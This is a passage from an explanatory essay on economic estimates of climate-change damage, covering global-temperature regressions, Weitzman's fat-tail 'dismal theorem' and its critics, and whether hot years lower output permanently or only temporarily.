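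| Year | Warming | Hot country: change in growth (points) | Hot country: income relative to baseline | Cool country: change in growth (points) | Cool country: income relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0°C | −1.2 | −11% | +0.4 | +5% |
| 2050 | 1.9°C | −2.4 | −38% | +0.8 | +18% |
| 2070 | 2.9°C | −3.7 | −66% | +1.0 | +40% |
| 2100 | 4.3°C | −5.9 | −92% | +1.2 | +93% |

Around 2059, the penalty in the hot country begins to exceed its 3 per cent growth, and income starts to fall from a peak of roughly twice its 2010 level. By the end of the century, income is about 14 per cent above its 2010 level, whereas without warming it would have grown fourteenfold.

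The world loss of 23 per cent combines paths like these. Hot countries dominate the total because most people live in them and because SSP5 assumes that poor countries catch up, which gives them a large share of the baseline economy of 2100. Burke and colleagues put the chance that the world as a whole gains at 29 per cent, so the central figure is quite uncertain. They also ran versions in which heat can affect growth for five more years, or in which rich and poor countries respond differently. Across all the versions, the chance of a loss above 20 per cent ranges from 44 to 88 per cent. Including the extra years makes the projected loss larger, mainly because cool countries stop gaining, but the estimates become too imprecise to show whether the damage is permanent.

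The global damage function is also almost linear in warming, rather than quadratic as in DICE, so the gap between the two views is widest at low levels of warming. At 2°C, Burke and colleagues find losses 2.5 to 100 times as large as those in the older models, even though their estimates leave out sea-level rise and tropical cyclones.

The two imaginary countries also show that the method limits a hot country's loss to 100 per cent of its income but puts no limit on a cool country's gain. If the projection ran for long enough, the gains would outgrow the losses and warming would make the world richer on balance, which is hard to believe. This suggests that the curve is more credible over the next few decades than over centuries.

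### When the whole planet warms at once

The constant for each year, ν_t, removes world recessions from the regression, but it also removes any harm that a hot year does to every country at once. If a warm planet brings droughts on three continents and food prices rise everywhere, ν_t removes the shared loss just as it would remove the effect of an oil shock. The regression therefore measures only the effect of a country being hotter than usual in a year when others are not, even though climate change warms all countries together.

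In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) therefore use the average temperature of the whole planet, oceans included. Both this temperature and world GDP have risen for a century, so the two would appear related even if neither affected the other. To avoid this problem, Bilal and Känzig predict each year's global temperature from its values two or more years earlier and call the prediction error a temperature shock. Most shocks are only 0.1 or 0.2°C. They come from natural variation such as volcanic eruptions, the solar cycle and El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every two to seven years.

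For every horizon h from 0 to 10 years, Bilal and Känzig then run a separate regression:

y_{t+h} − y_{t−1} = α_h + θ_h × shock_t + controls + error

y is the logarithm of GDP per head, so the left side is the growth in GDP per head from the year before the shock to h years after it. Plotting θ_0 to θ_10 shows how the damage develops. A shock scaled up to 1°C lowers world GDP by 2 to 3 per cent in the same year, and the loss then grows. In data for 173 countries since 1960, it peaks at 14 per cent after six years (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 22 per cent). In data for 43 countries since 1860, it peaks at 18 per cent after five years (6 to 30 per cent). Part of the loss remains after ten years.

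After a 1°C shock, the planet slowly cools again, though about half a degree of the warming remains for years, so the shock's effect differs from that of a permanent 1°C rise. To estimate the effect of permanent warming, Bilal and Känzig add up the GDP losses over the whole period and divide them by the sum of the extra temperature over the same period. For example, if GDP were on average 11 per cent lower while the planet was on average half a degree warmer, the permanent effect would be a loss of 22 per cent per degree. Their actual estimates are 22 per cent per degree in the shorter dataset and 34 per cent in the longer one.

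In the 2024 versions of their working paper, Bilal and Känzig reported that 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by 12 per cent. Their revision of January 2026 raised this to more than 20 per cent, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper that year. The two headline figures probably measure different quantities, so the estimate has changed less than they suggest. The old figure is close to the peak response to a temporary shock, which has risen only to 14 per cent, while the new one refers to permanent warming.

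Bilal and Känzig also build a growth model in which global temperature lowers productivity. If the world warms by 2°C between 2024 and 2100, to 3°C above pre-industrial levels, GDP per head in 2100 is 53 per cent below the baseline, with a confidence interval of 29 to 77 per cent. The social cost of carbon is more than $1,200 a tonne. When they apply the same method to each country's own temperature, the loss is about 3 per cent per degree and the social cost of carbon is $149 a tonne, so almost all of the difference comes from the choice of temperature.

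In their model, each rise in temperature lowers the level of GDP for a very long time, so growth is slower for as long as the planet keeps warming. They estimate that by 2019 warming was cutting annual world growth by a third, and that GDP per head would now be over 20 per cent higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960.

### Adding weather abroad to older models

Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler method. They re-estimate three published regressions of growth on local weather, using data for 169 countries, and then add the average temperature and rainfall of all countries to each regression. The first regression is from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. The second, from Kahn and colleagues, uses the weather's departure from a moving average of recent decades. The third is from the since-retracted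 paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, though Neal and colleagues fitted it to their own national data.

These are the median losses of world GDP in 2100:

| Regression | Local weather only | Global weather added |
|---|---|---|
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | 28% | 86% |
| Kotz, Levermann and Wenz | 11% | 40% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 4% | 19% |

Neal and colleagues summarize this as an increase from about 11 to about 40 per cent, averaged across models. Those numbers match the middle row, while a plain average of the three medians would be 14 and 48 per cent. The losses are differences between very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) and rapid emission cuts (SSP1-2.6), so they exclude any damage that would occur even with rapid cuts.

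The increase is so large because the new term applies to every country, including cool ones. With local weather alone, the Burke regression projects a gain of 139 per cent for Greenland in 2100. With global weather added, even the least affected country loses 43 per cent. The remaining differences between the three models come largely from their assumptions about adaptation. In the Burke regression, a hot planet depresses growth for as long as it stays hot. In the other two, only changes or departures from the recent norm do harm, so an economy eventually adjusts to any climate.

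When Neal and colleagues fitted the DICE damage function to their higher loss estimates, the optimal warming in DICE fell from 2.7°C to about 1.7°C. Changing only the damage function in a standard cost-benefit model can therefore support the case for much faster emission cuts.

### An 18 per cent loss already?

If warming does this much harm, some of the loss should already have happened. In June 2026, the New South Wales Net Zero Commission, which advises the state government, published an estimate by Timothy Neal for New South Wales, Australia's largest state economy. UNSW's *Climate change could already be costing NSW billions* (2026) reports his estimate that output in 2024 was 18.1 per cent lower than it would have been without human-caused warming. The estimated loss is A$21,288 per person, or about US$14,900 in the conversion by Xinhua's *Climate change already costing Australia's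 NSW billions* (2026). The two figures imply output of roughly A$96,000 per person, compared with A$118,000 without that warming.

Neal ran three economic models with the actual weather since 1975, then with the same weather minus the warming trend. The cooler version still includes hot years, floods and droughts. The gap between the two economies widens steadily from the mid-1990s. Spread over 49 years, a loss of 18 per cent means growth is about 0.4 percentage points a year slower, a difference small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary booms and slumps.

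The models' estimated losses range widely, from 4 to 33 per cent. State output figures also start only in 1990, so Neal had to reconstruct earlier years from world GDP and population. Most importantly, global temperature accounts for 17.6 of the 18.1 percentage points, and the state's own weather for only about half a point. Anyone who doubts that global temperature belongs in these regressions has little reason to accept the 18 per cent. Bilal and Känzig's estimate for the world is similar, but this is not strong confirmation, because both estimates rely on much the same few decades of global temperature data.

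### How heat could do this much damage

Warming slows growth most directly by lowering productivity. People work more slowly in the heat and crops yield less. In Bilal and Känzig's growth model, a temporary 1°C rise in global temperature lowers productivity by 4 per cent at its worst.

The loss from a hot year lasts longer because people invest less. Burke and colleagues show this with a textbook growth model in which people save a fixed share of their income. When heat reduces income, investment falls, and the country starts the next year with fewer machines and buildings than it would have had. The effect is weaker if people save more afterwards to catch up, but households tend to draw on their savings after a bad year. Bilal and Känzig find that investment and capital fall after a global temperature shock, and in their model this adds about a fifth to the long-run loss. Heat might also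 slow innovation by making it harder to think, which would reduce growth more permanently.

Neal and colleagues suspect that trade explains why global temperature would matter so much more than local temperature, but they have not tested this hypothesis. In an ordinary year, some countries have bad harvests and others have good ones, so a country in trouble can import what it needs at a reasonable price. When the whole planet is hot, they suggest, more countries have bad weather at once, and trade no longer protects them. Prices rise, and factories far from the bad weather run short of supplies.

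Bilal and Känzig also considered this possibility and found that trade alone could not account for the gap. They favour extreme weather as the explanation, because droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on ocean temperatures and atmospheric moisture around the globe, and so follow global temperature much more closely than local temperature. They measured four kinds of extremes (heat, drought, wind and rain) and estimated how each affects GDP. Together, these extremes explained about half of the effect of warming. The other half has no established cause, which is a concern because their estimate is so far above earlier ones.

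### Objections to using global temperature

The most serious statistical problem with using global temperature is the small number of independent observations. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel can use thousands of separate local hot spells. In a regression on global temperature since 1960, adding countries barely helps, because all 173 share the same 60 annual values. The number of independent shocks is smaller still, because the shocks last for more than a year.

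Bilal and Känzig use standard errors that allow for this, which is why their confidence intervals are so wide. Their best reply is the dataset that begins in 1860, which has fewer countries but covers 160 years and yields a similar estimate. Estimates from several shorter periods are also similar, including 1860–1928, when the world economy was very different. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a similar loss in each period, but the size of the loss remains uncertain.

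World business cycles cause a related problem. A constant for each year would remove their effect, but a regression on global temperature cannot include one because it would absorb the temperature as well. If a strong El Niño coincides with a recession that has other causes, the regression may attribute the lost output to the heat. Bilal and Känzig control for world recessions, past GDP, commodity prices and interest rates, and they check whether any single year drives the result. Their estimates hardly change, and leaving out the recession controls makes the estimated loss smaller. They also get comparable results after excluding El Niño and volcanic eruptions. These checks address the problem fairly well. The estimate from Neal and colleagues is more open to it, because their main equations contain no controls for recessions or oil prices, although their result holds when they control for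 El Niño and for the concentration of carbon dioxide.

The economy could also affect temperature, since a weak economy emits less carbon dioxide. This would cool the planet slightly after a downturn, so estimates that ignore it would understate the damage from warming. Bilal and Känzig find that correcting for it makes almost no difference.

Extrapolating from small shocks to large ones is harder to defend. Nobody has observed a sudden 1°C shock, so the estimates come from multiplying the effect of one or two tenths of a degree by five or ten. Within the small range they can observe, Bilal and Känzig find no sign that larger shocks do disproportionate harm, and cool shocks raise GDP much as warm ones lower it. These findings provide little evidence about the effects of 2 or 3°C of warming. Tipping points could make the true loss larger, and adaptation that only pays off under lasting warming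 could make it smaller.

Emmerling and colleagues tested these damage estimates against recent growth. They took the IMF's five-year growth forecasts for 2011 to 2019, subtracted the damage implied by each of nine published damage functions, and checked whether the adjusted forecasts were closer to actual growth. Most of the functions made the forecasts slightly more accurate. The one from Bilal and Känzig made the average forecast worse in three of five periods. For 2015–2019, it implied marked falls in income per head in countries such as Canada, Japan and Egypt, whose economies grew. The function from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel did better, but mostly because its yearly effects are small, and it reduced the forecast error by only 0.6 per cent.

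Bilal and Känzig argue that nobody noticed the damage because warming comes in small steps that ordinary fluctuations hide. The forecast test weakens that defence because it compares their function with the growth that forecasters expected in each country. It does not refute them, because the planet warmed by only about 0.2°C in those years and the damage they estimate takes five or six years to peak, so a five-year forecast captures mainly the build-up. When Emmerling and colleagues looked only at the error accumulated by the fifth year, the same function improved the forecasts. Some of that improvement may be luck, because the IMF has been too optimistic about growth since the 1970s, before most of the warming, and any function that predicts large losses everywhere will partly correct for that optimism.

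## Third view: the average loss matters less than the worst outcomes

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought the main reason to cut emissions was the small chance of catastrophe. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) applies the reasoning behind fire insurance, which most homeowners buy even though few houses burn down. If he was right, the choice between a central damage estimate of 3 per cent and one of 23 per cent matters less than it seems, because neither describes the outcomes governments should most want to avoid.

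Most of the worst outcomes would come after 2100. The oceans absorb heat slowly, and Weitzman expects in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012) that warming of 12°C would take millennia. But carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so emissions this century could commit the world to such warming. Even an accurate estimate of GDP in 2100 would therefore leave out much of this risk.

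### How a 1 per cent chance can outweigh a 3 per cent loss

A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists express this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. Weitzman uses a standard one:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, utility is −1/C. A fall in consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by 1, while a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers it by 50. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

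If baseline consumption is 1 and utility is −1 divided by consumption, a future in which everyone loses 3 per cent for certain has a utility of −1/0.97, or −1.03. A future with a 99 per cent chance of no loss and a 1 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent of consumption has an expected utility of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−100), or −1.99. This second future has an average loss of under 1 per cent, but it is as bad as losing about half of all consumption for certain.

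This result depends heavily on how much survives the disaster:

| Consumption left after a disaster with a 1% chance | Average loss | Certain loss that would be equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 91% |

A disaster with a 1 per cent chance would have to destroy about three quarters of consumption to outweigh a certain loss of 3 per cent. The third view therefore depends on a disaster close to the collapse of civilisation, since even losing half of consumption would not be enough.

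### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that nobody can rule out such a collapse with enough confidence to ignore it. He calls his central result the dismal theorem.

He begins with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedbacks it would be 1.2°C. Feedbacks amplify the warming, and if g is their combined strength, climate sensitivity is

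S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

When g is close to 1, a small error in g produces a very large error in S. Weitzman inferred a 5 per cent chance that S exceeds 7°C from 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. An S of 7°C corresponds to a g of about 0.83. He added 0.067 to g for the carbon dioxide and methane that warmer soils and permafrost might release, which raised the threshold from 7°C to 11.5°C. His example used a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and he called both figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

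The theorem itself doesn't depend on those numbers. It compares the present with a time about two centuries away. Let present consumption be 1, and let Y be the logarithm of future consumption after climate damage. The value today of one extra, guaranteed unit of future consumption is

E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β reduces the value because the benefit comes later. The extra unit is worth most if people turn out to be very poor, so E[M] measures how much society should care about bad futures.

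Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s. If economists know s, the answer is finite:

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

They don't know s, which determines how widely outcomes spread and plays roughly the role of climate sensitivity. They have to estimate it from n observations and some prior belief, which Weitzman writes as s^(−k). Averaging over every value of s that the evidence allows turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution:

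f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

where v is the variance in the data. The two distributions look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t has a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes become unlikely only slowly as they grow more severe. Its probabilities shrink as a power of y, while the harm, e^(−ηy), grows exponentially as y falls.

With n + k = 10 and η = 2, for example, moving from y = −10 to y = −100 in the far tail makes an outcome about 10 billion times less likely but multiplies the harm by about 10⁷⁸. Because the harm keeps growing faster than the probability falls, E[M] is infinite, and when η is above 1 the expected loss of utility is infinite too. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough for these expectations to be finite.

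Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk even slightly. But the infinity comes entirely from futures in which consumption is too low for anyone to survive. At y = −10, consumption is already one 22,000th of today's.

### Someone has to choose a cap

Weitzman knew this, and put a floor under consumption. He tied it to the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate by dividing what people would pay for a slightly lower risk of death by the reduction in risk. If λ is that value as a multiple of yearly consumption, the floor is

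D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

Weitzman puts λ at around 100 for an individual. He thinks it should be much higher for civilisation as a whole, and tries 1,000. With η at 2, the floor is 1 per cent of present consumption when λ is 100, and 0.1 per cent when λ is 1,000. Any such floor makes the expected loss finite, so the theorem, strictly stated, is that E[M] rises without limit as λ does.

With η at 2 and no discounting, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a probability q of ruin is

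qλ / (1 + qλ)

In Weitzman's own example, the chance of ruin is 0.5 per cent and λ is 1,000, which makes avoiding that risk worth 83 per cent of consumption. If λ is 100, avoiding the same risk is worth 33 per cent. The scientific assumptions are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

In his 2011 reply to critics, Weitzman called the infinite expected loss "a side show". His main claim, which is weaker and much harder to dismiss, was that cost-benefit analysis of climate change depends on how economists cut off the worst outcomes, and that they usually do this without much thought.

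### Nordhaus on the conditions

Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His earlier draft on the same subject, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), gives the reasoning in detail.

One condition is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might destroy the Earth but could be deflected for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function and no floor, society would pay the $10 trillion however small the chance of a collision, even at one in 10²⁰. But real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

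The tail also has to be fat enough for the assumed aversion to risk, η. If the chance that consumption falls below a low level c is proportional to c^a, the expected loss is infinite only when η is at least a + 1. Nordhaus estimated a from the economic history of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per head fell by at least 15 per cent in about 11 per cent of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 per cent. For all these disasters together, a is about 4.2, so η would have to be above 5 for the expected loss to be infinite. He concludes that the tail of past disasters is too thin for the theorem to apply.

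That is only partly reassuring. For falls of more than 70 per cent, Nordhaus's estimate of *a* drops to about 2.4, which lowers the threshold for η to 3.4, not far above the 3 that Weitzman considers normal. More importantly, wars and collapses in commodity prices caused most of the worst cases, and they struck one country or region while others could still trade and send aid. The data contain no collapse of the whole world economy, so they provide little evidence of how likely one is.

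Nordhaus also looked for a physical limit on climate sensitivity, using an Antarctic ice core that records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Because warming releases carbon dioxide, the relation between the two in the core exaggerates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, and so gives an upper bound. He obtained about 11°C and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. This removes the infinity, but an economist still has to decide how much damage 12°C would do.

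His last objection is that the theorem includes no policy. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect what governments choose to do. Governments could also wait to see how bad things get if emissions were easy to reverse, but Weitzman points out that they are not. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation.

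### Pindyck on bounded harm and other catastrophes

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck accepts that the tail may be fat but doubts that much follows from this. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) compares two distributions of warming, both of which give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. The fat-tailed distribution gives a 4.1 per cent chance of more than 10°C, and the thin-tailed one gives 0.7 per cent. In his damage function, 10°C of warming destroys 91 per cent of consumption.

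He then calculates the average value of an extra unit of consumption relative to its value in a world without warming. With η at 2, this ratio is 13 under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one. The fat-tail ratio becomes finite if the harm stops growing at some temperature. If it stops at 10°C, his formulas give roughly 13 for both tails. If it stops at 20°C, they give about 21 for the fat tail and still about 13 for the thin one.

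When the cap is below about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution makes the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it gives more probability to warming of 2 to 4.5°C. So where the cap is set matters at least as much as how fat the tail is. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues have since derived the conditions a utility function must meet to keep a cost-benefit result from being fragile in this way.

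Pindyck also objects that climate change is only one possible catastrophe. Nuclear terrorism or a highly contagious virus might be as likely and arrive sooner. Suppose society faces 12 such threats and would give up 10 per cent of GDP to avoid any one of them. It can't spend 120 per cent of GDP, so it must spend less on each. The other threats also make preventing a climate disaster more valuable, because they might leave the world poorer and a further loss would then do more harm, but Pindyck expects the budget limit to outweigh this effect unless the threats are few.

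Weitzman anticipated this objection and considered climate change unusually worrying. He estimated that, over two centuries, a climate cataclysm was thousands of times more likely than a large asteroid strike. That comparison relies on his estimate of a 1 per cent chance of 20°C of warming, the weakest number in his argument. He argued more convincingly that other possible catastrophes are no reason to ignore this one.

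The two economists agree that the possibility of an extreme outcome is central to climate policy. Pindyck thinks a significant chance of catastrophe can justify expensive insurance even without a fat tail, provided that the insurance works and its cost is reasonable.

### Climate sensitivity has narrowed

In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2 to 4.5°C and could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies behind that range. Nordhaus objected that averaging wastes information, because several partly independent studies together should give a narrower range than a typical study alone.

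Climate scientists later combined evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and ancient climates to estimate how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Its very likely range was 2 to 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper end. This leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 5°C, whereas Weitzman had started from a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C.

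The feedback formula magnifies the difference. A sensitivity of 5°C corresponds to a g of 0.76. Adding Weitzman's 0.067 for soils and permafrost raises the sensitivity to 6.9°C, compared with his 11.5°C. The fat-tailed distribution in his later papers gave a 1.4 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeds 10°C. A distribution of the same shape fitted to the newer range gives about 0.2 per cent. If 10°C means ruin and λ is 100, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid it falls from 58 per cent to under 20 per cent.

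The theorem still holds, because the refitted tail is still fat and an uncapped loss is still infinite. In practice the argument is much weaker, at least where it relies on warming of 10 or 20°C. Much now depends on whether warming of 4 to 6°C would be ruinous, and climate evidence is of limited help in answering that. Weitzman had argued from the start that even with a firm limit on temperature, the damage would be almost entirely uncertain.

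### Growth underneath the damage

In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* (2013), Nicholas Stern argues that the standard economic models can hardly project a catastrophe, because their assumptions about growth, damage and risk come close to building in a modest result. Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, thinks the underlying climate models also understate the risks, because they omit processes that are hard to represent.

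DICE assumes that warming barely slows growth, so even after extreme warming the future economy is much larger than today's. Weitzman gives the example of 10°C of warming after two centuries. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the economy would become 55 times as large as today's without climate damage. The DICE damage function at the time reduces that by 19 per cent, to 44 times today's size, which is equivalent to slowing annual growth from 2 to 1.9 per cent.

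Weitzman cites a study in which warming of 11 to 12°C would bring lethal heat at least once a year to the places where more than half of today's population lives. Such heat would kill people after about six hours, even if they were in the shade and soaked with water. It is hard to see how an economy could keep growing at almost its normal rate in those conditions.

In standard models, higher consumption can also make up for the harm from warming. This is reasonable if the main effects are more expensive food and more air conditioning, but less so for damage to health or the loss of species. When economists ran DICE with a utility function that makes such losses harder to replace, the optimal emission cuts were much faster, even without uncertainty about temperature.

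Stern's criticism shows that these models would miss a collapse if one were coming. It doesn't show that a collapse is likely.

### Two curves that agree at 3°C

*Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) argues that the damage functions in these models have no real basis in theory or data. This criticism is most convincing at high temperatures. Economists estimating damage at 2 or 3°C of warming can at least study crops, workers and hot years. No modern economy has experienced 6°C of global warming, so the damage estimate at that level depends almost entirely on the formula's mathematical form.

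Weitzman demonstrated this by adding one term to the quadratic in the 2008 version of DICE. In the original, the share of consumption that remains after warming of T degrees is

1 / [1 + (T/20.46)²]

and in Weitzman's version it is

1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

The extra term is tiny at low temperatures and then grows very quickly:

| Warming | Loss, 2008 DICE | Loss, DICE-2023 | Loss, Weitzman |
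|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 5°C | 5.6% | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 12.5% | 50% |

Weitzman's curve gives slightly less damage than the current version of DICE at 3°C of warming, but four times as much at 6°C, so evidence about damage at 3°C cannot show which curve is right.

Weitzman chose a loss of 50 per cent at 6°C and 99 per cent at 12°C, then set his curve's parameters to produce those losses rather than deriving them from data. For 6°C he could cite a survey in which 52 experts expected, on average, that about three of five major tipping points would be crossed by that temperature. The survey supports expecting serious damage, but not any particular percentage. He wrote that "all damage functions are made up", particularly for extreme conditions.

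He then calculated what share of consumption it would be worth giving up permanently to avoid greenhouse gas concentrations equivalent to 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which is near the optimal level in some cost-benefit models. His main case assumes that η is 3, that damage begins only after 150 years, that growth is 2 per cent a year and that warming cannot exceed 18°C. The discount rate is 6 per cent, so a loss 150 years away is valued today at about 0.01 per cent of its size.

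| Assumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| Main case, with Weitzman's damage curve | 42% |
| Quadratic damage curve | about 0% |
| Warming capped at 12°C | 9% |
| Warming capped at 24°C | 62% |
| Thin-tailed climate sensitivity | 19% |
| Fat-tailed climate sensitivity | 73% |
| Growth of 3% a year | 5% |
| Growth of 1% a year | 84% |

All of these figures use the 2007 range for climate sensitivity, so the newer range would reduce them. Their spread is more informative than the 42 per cent figure. Raising the cap on warming from 12 to 24°C increases the result from 9 to 62 per cent, even though consumption is close to zero at both temperatures on Weitzman's curve.

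Discounting can also remove almost all the weight given to catastrophe. When Weitzman replaced his values with Nordhaus's, setting η at 2 and discounting well-being itself by 1.5 per cent a year, the 42 per cent fell to about 1 per cent, even though the discount rate on consumption fell only from 6 to 5.5 per cent. In a model without uncertainty, the two sets of values give nearly the same policy, so economists who test them only on central estimates would not notice the difference.

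## Does a hot year lower output once or for good?

Much of the gap between the first two views depends on whether the damage from a hot year lasts. Jarmo Kikstra and colleagues ran one of the models behind official carbon prices with and without lasting damage (University College London, *Economic cost of climate change could be six times higher*, 2021). World GDP in 2100 is about 6 per cent below the baseline if the damage does not last, and 37 per cent below if warming also affects growth. The larger loss could reach 51 per cent, depending on how strong that effect is.

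A jump of this size can occur even if only a small share of the damage is permanent. Suppose yearly damage rises in a straight line from nothing in 2026 to 6 per cent of output in 2100. If output recovers completely from each year's damage, the loss in 2100 is 6 per cent. If a tenth of each year's damage is permanent, the loss is about 24 per cent, and if 18 per cent is permanent, it is about 37 per cent. Economists therefore need a fairly precise estimate of how much of the damage lasts, and the data are poorly suited to providing one.

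### Looking for a rebound

Suppose an extra degree lowers output by 1 per cent, and a country has one year that is a degree hotter than usual. Under a level effect, growth is 1 percentage point below normal that year and about 1 point above normal the next, as output returns to its old path. Under a growth effect, growth is 1 point below normal that year and normal afterwards, so output stays 1 per cent below its old path for good.

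Economists can look for the rebound by adding the previous year's temperature, called a lag, to the regression:

growth_t = g + β₀T_t + β₁T_{t−1} + error

Under a pure level effect, β₁ equals −β₀, so the two cancel. Under a pure growth effect, β₁ is zero and the whole initial loss remains. With more lags, the sum of the temperature coefficients gives the permanent part of the loss.

A regression without lags can't detect a rebound, because it treats every loss as permanent. The main regression by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel has no lags. In *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025) simulated economies in which heat lowers output for only one year. When they ran a regression without lags on the simulated data, it wrongly indicated a growth effect.

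Growth also tends to carry over from one year to the next, which complicates the test. If a share ρ of last year's growth carries over, a pure level effect requires two lags of temperature, with

β₁ = −β₀(1 + ρ) and β₂ = β₀ρ

If β₀ is −1 and ρ is 0.3, for example, the coefficients are −1, +1.3 and −0.3. They still add up to zero, but an economist who leaves out last year's growth or the second lag will get the wrong answer. The choice of lags was also disputed in the debate over the paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, which has since been retracted.

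In practice, the sum is very imprecise. Hot years tend to follow hot years (the correlation between one year's temperature and the next is about 0.5 in the data Burke and colleagues used), so it is hard to tell which year's heat caused the harm. Temperature also explains very little of the variation in growth. *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) finds that even a flexible curve accounts for only 0.4 per cent of the variation that remains after country averages and regional shocks are removed.

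Economists can therefore read the same coefficients in opposite ways. Dell, Jones and Olken took their lags as evidence of a growth effect in poor countries. Newell and colleagues point out that the coefficients change sign after the first year and sum to less than the initial effect, which looks more like a rebound. They also reran Burke and colleagues' versions with one to five lags and found the same reversal. They couldn't distinguish the sum from zero in any of those versions. That doesn't show that the sum is zero, and even a small amount of permanent damage can produce a large loss by 2100.

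### Eight hundred regressions

Newell and colleagues then tried to use data to choose among the possible models. They ran 800 regressions, combining five ways of representing temperature, five of representing rainfall, eight sets of controls for other trends, and four assumptions about persistence (level or growth effects, each with or without three lags).

They tested how well each regression predicted growth in data that had not been used to fit it. In the main test, they fitted the regression to about 20 years of data, predicted growth in the next five, and repeated this for several periods. A second test used later years to predict earlier ones, and a third held back a random fifth of the data. They then eliminated the regressions that predicted significantly worse than the others, which left 60, 53 and 32 in the three tests.

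The survivors included level effects, growth effects and regressions with no temperature in them at all. More level models survived than growth models, 55 against 27 among those that include temperature, but Newell and colleagues could not rule out that a growth model is the best one. For 2100 under very high emissions, the surviving models imply:

| Type of model | 95% interval for the change in world GDP |
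|---|---|
| Level effect | −8.5% to +1.8% |
| Growth effect | −84% to +359% |

The level models centre on losses of 1 to 3 per cent, about the same as the older integrated assessment models. The growth models are close to useless for policy. One result is an absurd gain of 359 per cent from warming, which arises because the models let small gains in cool countries compound for 90 years.

The regression by Burke and colleagues did not survive any of the three tests. Small changes to it also produce very different losses:

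| Change to the regression | World GDP in 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | −23% |
| Add temperature cubed | −11% |
| Give each region its own constant for each year | +10% |
| Remove the trends for individual countries | +12% |
| Leave out about 4% of the observations | −49% |

The loss in the last row more than doubled simply because Newell and colleagues had to drop some early years to make room for lags. The estimate is this unstable because 58 per cent of world output in 2010 came from countries with average temperatures between 10 and 15°C. The United States, Japan and China, at about 14°C, are just above the 13°C peak. If the peak is at 15.4°C, as in another of the regressions, they gain from the first degree of warming instead of losing.

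These tests are stronger evidence that the 23 per cent figure is fragile than that it is wrong. A country trend can keep a boom like China's from biasing the estimated effect of heat and still predict badly, because a curve fitted to 20 years of growth can be far off when extended by another five. Temperature also contributes so little to prediction that the tests can hardly distinguish accurate estimates of its effect from inaccurate ones.

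Level models give a narrow interval because they assume that losses don't compound, and they would do so even if that assumption were false. The interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty about whether the effect is temporary. The choice of lags matters even among level models, since those that allow for three years of delayed effects centre on losses of about 5 per cent.

The best evidence for level effects in this work is that, in the surviving growth models with lags, the later effects are about as large as the first-year effect and have the opposite sign. Newell and colleagues also find a fairly clear loss in the level of output in poor countries at average temperatures above 18°C, but no detectable loss in rich ones.

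### Damage that lasts for years but not forever

Nath and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right. In their account, a permanently hotter country grows more slowly for a decade or more, then grows as fast as the rest of the world again, but at a lower level of income.

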